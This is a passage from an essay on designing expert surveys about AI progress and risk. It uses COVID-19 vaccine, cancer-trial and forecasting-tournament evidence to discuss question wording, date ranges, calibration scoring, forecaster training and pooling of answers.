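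Surveys also cause confusion by using the term HLMI for different things. An older survey reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than ESPAI's. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Its forecasters gave a median date of 2030. They were different people answering a different question, so their date doesn't contradict ESPAI's.

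### Percentages and odds

The response format can matter even more for rare events. As part of the XPT project, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about existential risk, the risk of a disaster such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples.

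Both explanations are plausible. People answering in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest available number, although it is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. Examples of very unlikely events may lead people to treat extinction as one of them. Either way, the public doesn't seem to have had a settled estimate for the survey to measure. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

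AI researchers' answers varied much less in ESPAI, which had four questions about extremely bad outcomes. One was about the overall value of the future, and the others were more directly about extinction. AI Impacts found a median answer of 5% to three of the four questions and 10% to the other. This suggests the 5% figure doesn't depend on one unusual phrase. But it doesn't rule out the effect seen in the public among AI researchers, because all four questions called for percentages.

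The median also exaggerates the difference between the four questions. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. When many people answer 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half. Publishing the full distribution of answers would make this clear.

### A vote share reported as a probability

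LEAP faced a different problem when it asked about the general pace of AI progress, because no dataset can settle the answer. It gave panelists three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The third is in between. LEAP therefore asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match in December 2030. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

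The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That was wrong, partly because the scenario closest to reality may still be a poor match. Panelists could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 even if AI had not cured any cancers, as long as the other scenarios were further from reality.

The other mistake was to treat a share of votes as a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both have an expected vote share of 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance. We can't work out which view an expert holds from the expected vote share alone.

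After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In a December blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

LEAP could have asked for the probability that the rapid scenario would get more votes than either of the others. The answer would be a real probability that researchers could give a Brier score after the vote. LEAP's question about AGI already works much like this, because a majority vote of the panel will settle it. Forecasters would still be predicting other people's opinions, which may be wrong, so the report should say this wherever it gives the number.

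### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a draft survey includes the question "How likely is AI to cause a disaster?" Two experts with identical views could answer 90% and 0.1% if one is thinking of a fatal accident and the other of extinction.

The survey designer should choose an event that people could observe, such as deaths from a cyberattack carried out mainly by AI agents. Pandemics and many other dangers need separate questions.

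A threshold such as "at least 100 people killed within 30 days" is much clearer than the word "disaster." The choice of threshold can also change how much groups seem to disagree. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%, so the ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell from six to about two.

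**Date.** The attack must take place between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029. In a later project, Karger and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger. The two groups put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and 0.1%, respectively. They put the risk of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years at 40% and 30%. The two questions covered different events as well as different dates, but much of the disagreement seems to have been about when AI would become dangerous.

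Someone has to judge whether AI agents mainly carried out the attack. Where possible, a published measurement should settle the question. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by a METR benchmark. ESPAI's narrower tasks are harder to judge. They count as feasible when a leading lab could achieve them within a year if it chose to, and nobody can observe what a lab that didn't try could have achieved.

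No benchmark exists for deaths from cyberattacks, so the designer could name three independent investigators to decide the answer by majority vote, using official reports, by June 30, 2030. If the evidence about AI's role is unclear, the answer counts as no. Respondents need to know this rule because it makes a "yes" less likely.

Respondents should be able to enter any percentage, including decimals. The survey can then show the answer as odds and ask them to confirm it, so that someone who enters 1% sees that it means 1 in 100. It should offer "no opinion" as a separate choice from 50%, and it shouldn't give example probabilities.

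The question now reads:

> What is the probability that the three investigators will rule, by June 30, 2030, that a cyberattack carried out mainly by AI agents between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 killed at least 100 people within 30 days?

A random half of the panel should get a second wording of the same question, which asks for odds in the form "1 in ___." With 100 people in each half, the survey could detect a fairly small framing effect. If individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the 95% margin of error on the ratio between the two groups' typical answers is a factor of about 1.9.

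If the two medians are 0.5% and 1 in 250, the wording has made little difference and the designer can reasonably combine the answers. If they are 2% and 1 in 100,000, the result depends mostly on the response format, and the designer should publish the medians separately because combining the answers would hide this.

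## Asking for dates

Experts answering the cyberattack question give a probability for a fixed period, whereas those answering surveys about AI timelines often estimate when a named event will happen. Medical experts have erred in both directions when forecasting dates. Lead investigators were far too optimistic about closing their trials on time, but vaccine specialists in 2020 expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take longer than it did.

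### The vaccine survey of 2020

For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) invited 72 vaccine specialists to take a short survey, and 28 answered between June 23 and July 5, 2020. The respondents had a median of 25 years' experience, and most worked at universities in Canada. Each gave a soonest, best and latest estimate for three milestones in the US or Canada. The table shows the typical answers, taken from McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, and what happened.

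| Milestone | Soonest | Best | Latest | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 9, 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

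The first date is when Pfizer announced that its vaccine was 90% effective, according to the list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. The other two dates come from *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, a follow-up by the same team, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022).

All three milestones came before even the typical "soonest" date, though the last one only narrowly. The specialists probably made one mistake rather than three, since their best estimates were each about four months too late and the gaps between them were about right. For example, they expected about six months between vaccinating people at high risk and vaccinating everyone, and it took about five. Most of the error was in the date of the first trial results, and it carried over to the two later dates.

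US officials had suggested that the public could have a vaccine in early 2021, and the researchers note in their follow-up that such projections in the media proved more accurate than the specialists' forecasts. The difference is small, since early 2021 was perhaps three months too soon and the specialists' date was four or five months too late. The researchers also surveyed about 2,000 members of the public, whose median dates were August 2021 in the US and September in Canada. The specialists' 25 years of experience with vaccines gave them no visible advantage on this question.

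The specialists did better on setbacks. They gave a median 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, and the trial succeeded. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the public's median of 55%. They also gave a 30% chance, against the public's 59%, that the first widely used vaccine would receive a boxed warning, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for serious or life-threatening side effects. Pfizer's vaccine had no boxed warning when the FDA fully approved it in August 2021. But the question had no closing date, so it can never be settled as "no", because the FDA could always add a warning later.

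The 40% chance that the first large trial would fail is also hard to reconcile with the dates. If it had failed, people at high risk might have had to wait for another vaccine, yet the specialists' best estimate for vaccinating them was only about a month after the first results. Perhaps they expected results from other trials soon afterwards, or gave dates assuming that nothing would go wrong. Survey designers should tell respondents whether to allow for setbacks.

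*COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, October 2020) combined expert interviews with a mathematical model. It gave a 50% chance that a vaccine good enough for a strict regulator would exist by the end of April 2021, and an 85% chance by the end of that year. Regulators authorized the first vaccines in December 2020. This forecast was also late, but it isn't clearly wrong, because events should come before a forecaster's 50% date half the time.

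### Milestones in Parkinson's disease

*Comparison of Patient and Expert Perceptions of the Attainment of Research Milestones* (Kane, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) covers a field with no emergency to speed it up. Between January and April 2019, 249 specialists in Parkinson's disease estimated the probability that each of 11 research milestones would be reached in various periods, the last of which was "longer than 10 years." The average probability they gave for success within six years ranged from 27%, for FDA approval of a gene therapy, to 55%, for a medical society's acceptance of a measure based on wearable sensors.

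The researchers left assessing the accuracy of these forecasts to a later study. The 11 averages add up to 4.8, so the specialists as a group expected about five of the milestones to be reached by early 2025. If the milestones are independent, a well-calibrated group could easily see anywhere from two to eight reached. Even a full set of results would therefore reveal a bias only if it were large.

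One of the milestones shows why questions should use calendar dates. In February 2025, the FDA approved the first brain implant for Parkinson's that adjusts its stimulation to the patient's symptoms. That was just over six years after the survey opened and just under six years after it closed, so whether a forecast that it would happen within six years was correct depends on when the specialist answered.

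### Why projects run late and fields run early

A trial closes on time only if funding, approvals, staffing and recruitment all go roughly to plan. One unforeseen delay is enough to make it late, and few events could lead it to close ahead of schedule.

A milestone for a whole field needs only one project to succeed. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from August 2020, gives the usual failure rates for drugs and vaccines. Of the products that reach phase III, the large final trials, 42% fail, and regulators turn down 15% of the rest. A product entering phase III therefore has a chance of about 0.58 × 0.85, or 49%. At the time of the vaccine survey, three candidates had reached that phase. If their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was

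1 − (1 − 0.49)³ = 0.87

Adding the eight candidates in phase II and the 11 in phase I, using the failure rate for each phase, raises the figure to 99%. The true chance was lower, because one unexpected fact about the virus could have made many of the vaccines fail at once. Still, the field as a whole was very likely to succeed, even though the head of any one project faced roughly even odds or worse.

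Money and parallel work also shortened development. Suppose a trial takes 12 months and preparing a factory takes nine. A company that waits for the trial results before preparing the factory needs 21 months. If it does both at once it needs 12, but it wastes the factory if the vaccine fails. Companies rarely take that risk with their own money, but in 2020 governments took on much of it. Regulators also used emergency procedures to authorize the vaccines faster. According to the review, vaccines against rotavirus and human papillomavirus had each taken 15 years to develop. *Pandemic preparedness and response* reports that the first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the sequencing of the virus's genome to approval.

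The Covid-19 vaccine is an exception to the advice to start from the record of similar projects. Anyone who relied on that record in 2020 would have expected a vaccine in the 2030s. Specialists' forecasts were closer to the actual one year than to the 15 years the record suggested, but they were still too late.

Both mechanisms apply to AI. A company's launch date for its next model can slip for the same reasons as a trial. The question "When will any AI system do this?" is more like the vaccine race, because several rich companies are competing to be first and AI tools now speed up some of the research. But governments wanted the vaccine as soon as possible, whereas they might delay an AI system they consider dangerous. How many people will use AI at work depends on decisions by thousands of employers, so a single fast project can't determine it.

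### AI dates and what happened

The table shows some recent forecasts that events have already tested.

| Question | When people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
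| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the programming forecast, which LEAP's experts made. Within weeks, AI reached the level they had expected in 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the error is smaller than it sounds. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and the new model solved five.

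The second row uses METR's benchmark. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete by this measure took a human expert 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so AI had already made more than four fifths of the progress that the median expert expected by December.

LEAP's panel also underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the other panelists, forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

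The largest error is in the forecast about famous open problems from the December 2024 round of ESPAI. The researchers expected to wait almost 30 years, but the wait was less than two. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. In November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes.

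People still choose the problems and suggest the first strategies, so someone could argue that AI hasn't yet solved one alone. LEAP's version of the question avoids that argument by counting substantial help from AI. Its median expert in 2025 gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, 60% by 2040. One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but these forecasts look bad because the errors on programming, software tasks and mathematics all went in the same direction.

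Not all AI forecasts have been too slow. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in AI Digest's survey about 2025 was about right. But the forecasts depended heavily on when people answered. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%. People who answered after that gave much higher forecasts. Correcting these later forecasts for the early group's error would have made them less accurate.

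Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it has. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### The condition behind 2050

LEAP's most recent AGI forecasts date from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

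Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption lowers the chances to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2050 to about 2058. This conversion is rough, because the people who gave the median probability may not be the ones who gave the median year, but it shows that the panel puts the chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%.

Some much shorter forecasts depend on a different condition. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected this soonest had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. Automating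 AI research is a narrower achievement than AGI as LEAP defines it, so this date and LEAP's can both be right. LEAP's panel also answered before the mathematical results of the fall, and its next forecasts may give earlier dates.

### Asking for a range

A single date doesn't show how unsure the respondent is, so Kane and colleagues were right to ask for three. But "soonest" has no exact meaning. One specialist might use it for the date by which the event has a 10% chance of happening, and another for the earliest date that is physically possible, so nobody can say how many outcomes should fall outside the range.

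Attaching probabilities to the dates solves this. The questions could read:

> What is the probability that this will happen before 2100? Suppose that it does. By what date is there only a 10% chance that it will have happened? By what date is there a 90% chance? What date is it equally likely to happen before or after?

The opening question lets respondents answer "never," or at least "not this century." Without it, some people can't answer honestly. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving has no date by which it will be 90% likely, yet ESPAI asks half its respondents for that date. The curves that analysts fit to ESPAI answers, which Adamczewski discusses, can add to the problem. A curve that covers only future dates has to reach 100% eventually, so analysts who use one are assuming that the event will happen.

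Respondents give the early and late dates before the middle one because people who start with a best guess may not move far enough from it. They should also write down how the event could happen by their early date. A vaccine specialist who did this in June 2020 might have thought harder about what governments could achieve by paying for everything at once.

Finally, the survey can turn the answers into probabilities for fixed years and ask whether the respondent agrees with them. Since ESPAI's two question formats gave dates 17 years apart, many respondents will probably want to revise their answers.

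### Checking ten ranges

People's ranges are often too narrow, as the neurologists' were. The way to check is to measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. Suppose Carla gives dates for ten AI milestones, all of which eventually happen. The figures are invented and are in months from the day of the survey.

| Milestone | 10% date | Middle date | 90% date | Outcome | Position |
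|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 24 | 9 | Inside |
| B | 4 | 10 | 20 | 3 | Too early |
| C | 8 | 18 | 36 | 15 | Inside |
| D | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | Inside |
| E | 12 | 24 | 48 | 10 | Too early |
| F | 5 | 9 | 18 | 20 | Too late |
| G | 10 | 20 | 40 | 16 | Inside |
| H | 6 | 14 | 30 | 5 | Too early |
| I | 9 | 15 | 30 | 22 | Inside |
| J | 12 | 30 | 60 | 18 | Inside |

Carla's ranges should contain eight of the ten outcomes, with one outcome falling before its range and one after. They contain six, with three before and one after. She seems overconfident and her dates seem a little too late, but a perfectly calibrated person would get six or fewer about 12% of the time, so ten ranges are too few to be sure.

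Coverage alone would reward someone who answered "between one month and 60" every time, since those ranges contain everything. A fairer score adds a penalty for width. For 80% ranges, the standard version is

Score = width + 10 × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

and lower is better. Carla's range for B is 16 months wide and misses by one month, so it scores 26. Her average over the ten is 30.3, much better than the 59 that the catch-all range would get. If she had halved all her early dates, her coverage would have risen to nine out of ten, but her average score would hardly have changed, at about 30.1. The wider ranges would have cost her almost as much as the misses did.

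Suppose an analyst scores Carla after 12 months and makes her look much too slow by leaving out the milestones that haven't happened, which count in her favor. Five milestones have happened by then (A, B, D, E and H). Three of them came before her range, and none came after it, because F isn't late yet. Drawing straight lines between her dates gives the chance she assigned to each milestone happening by month 12. These chances add up to about four across all the milestones, and five happened, so she was only slightly slow.

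The record on AI dates has the same problem. A forecast of 2054 will prove too late if AI does the task sooner, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. Forecasts about famous mathematics problems are among the first long-range forecasts that anyone can score, because AI solved the problems so soon. The error was still enormous, but ESPAI also asked about many other tasks. The fair test is to add up the probabilities that respondents gave of AI being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number of tasks that AI can do.

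### Why there is no correction factor to borrow

In the vaccine survey, the actual waits were 50% to 70% as long as expected. Applying those ratios to LEAP's median year of 2050 would move it to between 2038 and 2043. The record of trial investigators would move it later, but we can't calculate how much later from whether their trials closed on time. A famous mathematics problem was solved sooner than expected, and if AGI came sooner by the same proportion, it would arrive in about 2028.

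Each of these adjustments depends on how many teams were competing, how much money they had and whether the rules changed along the way, so none measures a stable habit of experts. Those conditions could change again for AI before 2050. Survey organizers should publish the dates as respondents gave them, along with how often the panel's ranges have contained the outcome on similar questions that are now settled. If 80% ranges for 100 largely unrelated benchmarks have contained only 60 of the outcomes, analysts have good reason to widen the panel's range for the next benchmark, but not to move its date for AGI.

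## Training experts before they answer

A survey could try to improve experts' judgment before they answer, instead of widening the panel's ranges afterwards to correct for overconfidence.

### A randomized test with cancer experts

Doussau and colleagues collected their forecasts of cancer trials as part of a test of training. Between May and December 2017, they randomly assigned the 148 experts to two groups. One group first forecast five recently completed trials and learned how accurate those forecasts were, while the other had no practice. Everyone then forecast ongoing trials, about eight each on average.

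| | No practice | Practice with feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (95% interval) | 0.22 (0.20 to 0.24) | 0.21 (0.20 to 0.23) | 0.51 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Chance could easily explain all of these differences, so the training showed no benefit. The experts had some idea which trials would succeed, whether or not they had practiced.

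One reason may be that the experts were already fairly well calibrated. Calibration error adds directly to the Brier score, so perfect calibration would have improved the untrained group's score only from 0.22 to 0.21. To improve more than that, the experts had to get better at telling good treatments from bad ones, and an oncologist learns very little about the drugs in 25 trials from the results of five others.

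The test could also have missed a modest benefit. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between the groups, so the training might have improved the score by as much as 0.035 or worsened it by as much as 0.015. A 10% improvement, which would be respectable for a short exercise, is 0.022 and falls within that range. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.02 would take roughly 500 experts.

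### What five outcomes reveal

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five trials a 70% chance of success. The chance that three or fewer of the five succeed is

1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.47

Almost half of calibrated forecasters would therefore get three or fewer successes, which looks like overconfidence. An overconfident forecaster, whose trials succeed only half the time when they predict 70%, would get three or fewer 81% of the time. If a panel is half calibrated and half overconfident, a member who gets three or fewer has only a 63% chance of being overconfident, up from 50%.

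The table shows how often each kind of forecaster would see 60% or fewer of their 70% forecasts come true.

| Outcomes | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 81% |
| 20 | 23% | 87% |
| 50 | 8% | 94% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% |

The two are fairly easy to tell apart with 50 outcomes but not with five. A real practice session is even less informative, because few people would give all five trials the same probability. Some of the cancer experts may have adjusted in the wrong direction after seeing their five results.

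### Practice in diagnosis

Doctors can practise diagnosis on many more cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays for practice, then 10 new ones as a test. After each practice X-ray, one group learned only whether the diagnosis was right, another also got the correct diagnosis and an explanation, and a third got no feedback. The interns rated their confidence from 0 to 10 for every X-ray.

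| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses in the test | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Variance explained (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The last row shows how closely confidence and accuracy were correlated. The researchers called this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination, because interns who all overstated their accuracy by 30 percentage points could still get a perfect R² of 1. The improvement is also uncertain. If the figures are squared correlations across the 116 interns who finished, the gap between 0.05 and 0.19 is only about 1.1 standard errors.

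Feedback clearly made the interns better at reading X-rays. If we treat a confidence of 5.7 as 57%, those without feedback overestimated their accuracy by about eight percentage points, and those who got explanations underestimated it by about four. The overconfidence disappeared because the interns became more accurate, not because they became less confident. Staal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the interns got better at judging their own accuracy.

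Feedback worked less well on harder cases. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 written cases and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups got about 42% of the cases right. Feedback did not significantly change the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In a later analysis of only the correctly diagnosed cases, the trainees who got feedback were more underconfident than the others. Seeing their mistakes probably made them warier in general, but they did not learn which diagnoses to doubt.

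Much of the contrast is probably because the interns practiced on cases more like the ones they were tested on. They saw four X-rays for each of five possible answers, such as a collapsed lung or a tumor, and the test had two more of each. The trainees' 12 cases had 12 different diagnoses, including heart failure, scarlet fever and pregnancy, so learning the answer to one helped little with the next. Difficulty may also matter, since the interns' R² did not improve on difficult X-rays, though the test included only two of those.

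The speed of feedback can't explain the contrast, since both groups got the answers straight after each case. Speed matters more outside the experiments. A forecaster can practise on finished clinical trials in an afternoon, but has to wait years for the results of new ones. By then it's hard to remember the reasoning behind a forecast, let alone correct it.

Forecasting questions about AI are more like the trainees' 12 cases than the interns' X-rays. A question about a mathematics benchmark has little in common with one about employment, so practice on the first may not improve answers to the second.

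### Teaching doctors to use base rates

Training can also teach a forecasting method. In *How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice* (2024), Kupf, Thanner and colleagues taught doctors at a German hospital to start from the survival figures for similar patients and then adjust for the individual. The doctors received a lecture and a brochure with figures for the 21 cancers they saw most often. They forecast whether each patient would be alive in six months, during one month before the training and two months after it.

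The share of correct answers was 72.6% before the training, 74.0% in the first month after it and 84.3% in the second. Doctors with less than a year's experience in oncology improved the most, from 60.7% to 81.1%. The share of survival estimates within a third of the actual survival time rose only from 23.6% to 28.0%, which was not statistically significant.

These results are promising, but the study had only 18 doctors and no untrained group for comparison. Almost all the improvement came in the last month, after the researchers repeated the training. The second session may have caused it, or that month's patients may have been easier to forecast. The researchers had also reworded the question after the first month, from whether a death would be surprising to whether survival was more likely than not.

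### Training in forecasting tournaments

Stronger evidence for training comes from political forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments within a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2013. Participants forecast events such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to look for similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

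The table shows the average scores of people who worked alone. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half the published ones, which matches the scale used for medicine.

| Time of forecast | Untrained, year 1 | Trained, year 1 | Untrained, year 2 | Trained, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
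| Middle two weeks | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Last week | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.120 |

Training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 10%. Both calibration and discrimination improved, and the benefit lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. But in the first year, waiting from the first week of a question to the last improved untrained forecasters' scores by 0.065, about three times the largest gain from training.

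The cancer trial's results are compatible with an improvement of this size, since they do not rule out a gain of 0.02. The two studies' results may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The people who entered the forecasting tournament may not resemble busy specialists. To join, they had to complete about two hours of tests. They then answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and were paid $150 to $350 a year regardless of accuracy. They could see their own scores and a leaderboard. People who volunteered for this probably wanted to become better forecasters, and they had months to apply what the course taught.

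Volunteers were randomly assigned to training, so the comparison between the trained and untrained groups is fair, but it doesn't show that the course would work for a specialist who answers one short survey. Everyone in the tournament saw their scores, so the scores alone don't explain why the trained group did better. Seeing them may still have helped the trained volunteers use what they had learned.

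### Two minutes of advice for security officials

Military officers and civilian officials on advanced courses are closer to the busy specialists an AI survey needs. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 of them from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In most classes, over 90% took part, so the results don't depend on a few enthusiasts. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

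The officials were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes at the start reading that earlier classes had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less extreme answers. This group's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest.

That is a 6% improvement, close to the gains from the tournament course. The trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. About 91% of the gain came from greater caution. The officials answered the questions right after reading the advice, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

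Two minutes of advice may have helped the officials, when five practice trials did not help the cancer experts, because the advice drew on thousands of earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the officials, unlike the cancer experts, had a large error that was easy to correct. If statements are true 57% of the time, lowering a forecast from 90% to 70% improves the expected Brier score from 0.35 to 0.26.

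### When advice makes forecasts worse

Advice to be more cautious helps only people who are too confident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Reading such advice for two minutes would probably have made their forecasts worse.

The danger is greatest for rare events. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* advises officials to put the chance of something they consider unlikely closer to 40% than 10%. That is reasonable for questions like those in the survey, where statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. But LEAP's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and nothing in the officials' record justifies raising that estimate towards 40%. If the true chance is 2%, answering 40% instead of 2% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.02 to 0.16.

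Telling respondents that experts have underestimated AI progress can also create a framing effect, much as a question's wording can. The statement is accurate for several benchmarks, but respondents can infer from it the answer the organizers expect. If the panel's dates for AGI then move ten years earlier, readers can't tell whether the experts learned something or gave the answer they thought was expected.

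### What an AI survey can offer

A survey can reasonably begin with a few minutes of practice in the response format. Respondents could enter a probability below 1%, see it converted to odds, and give a date range for an event that might never happen. This would catch people who had misunderstood the task, as some of the cancer researchers in the replication study apparently had, though it wouldn't teach respondents anything about AI.

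Practice questions can also show whether an expert's answers are consistent, without waiting for outcomes. The security study gave random halves of some classes opposite versions of the same question, such as whether Boko Haram or ISIS had killed more civilians. The average probabilities for the two versions should have totaled 100%, but they totaled 110%. An AI survey could ask each respondent for the chance that a benchmark score will pass 80% by a certain date and, several questions later, for the chance that it won't. Someone whose answers total 120% can then correct them.

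Learning from outcomes takes much longer, so it suits panels like LEAP that question the same people every month. If three of each month's questions settled within a year, a panelist would eventually have 36 results from one year's questions. That is far better than five, but AI questions are often related, so the panelist would learn less from them than from 36 independent results. The questions should therefore cover several subjects and include some that are likely to resolve "no." Feedback should show the panelist's score beside a simple forecast's score, and the record could later help decide how much weight to give each person.

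A longer course is practical for some surveys. The tournament's course took 45 minutes, about as long as the median LEAP expert spent on each of the first surveys. A one-time survey like ESPAI would probably lose respondents if it took that much longer.

Organizers who offer training should give it to a random half of the panel and publish both sets of answers. If the trained experts score better over several waves of the survey on questions whose outcomes are known, the organizers can train everyone. Until then, they shouldn't claim that a short training module has made the panel free of bias, especially on questions about 2050, where nobody has tested whether training helps.

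## Combining the answers

A panel's combined forecast can be better than its typical member's, even if training has improved none of the members. Aggregation, or pooling, means combining many people's forecasts into one. The simplest method is to take the mean.

### Why the mean beats the typical member

Let p be one panelist's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts, and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Each panelist's error, p − o, is the sum of two gaps, p − m and m − o. If we square this sum and average it over the panel, the cross terms cancel, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. That leaves

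(m − o)² = average of (p − o)² − variance of the forecasts

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three experts put a trial's chance of success at 10%, 30% and 80%, and the trial succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. The variance is 0.087. The mean forecast is 40%, and its squared error is 0.36, which is 0.447 − 0.087.

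For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. The mean's error therefore can't exceed the average individual error, though it can easily exceed the best forecaster's. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because adding people who guess wildly raises the individual errors along with the variance. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, give an example with two small panels. The average individual squared error is 116.33 in one and 1.67 in the other, and the variances are 116.22 and 1.56. Averaging helps the first panel far more, but both end up with a squared error of 0.11.

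### The pooled oncologists

Pooling the oncologists' forecasts improved their Brier score from 0.29 to 0.247, but their AUC fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Benjamin and colleagues don't name the pooling rule in their abstract. If they took the mean, the variance among oncologists' forecasts for the same trial was about 0.043 (0.29 − 0.247), a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

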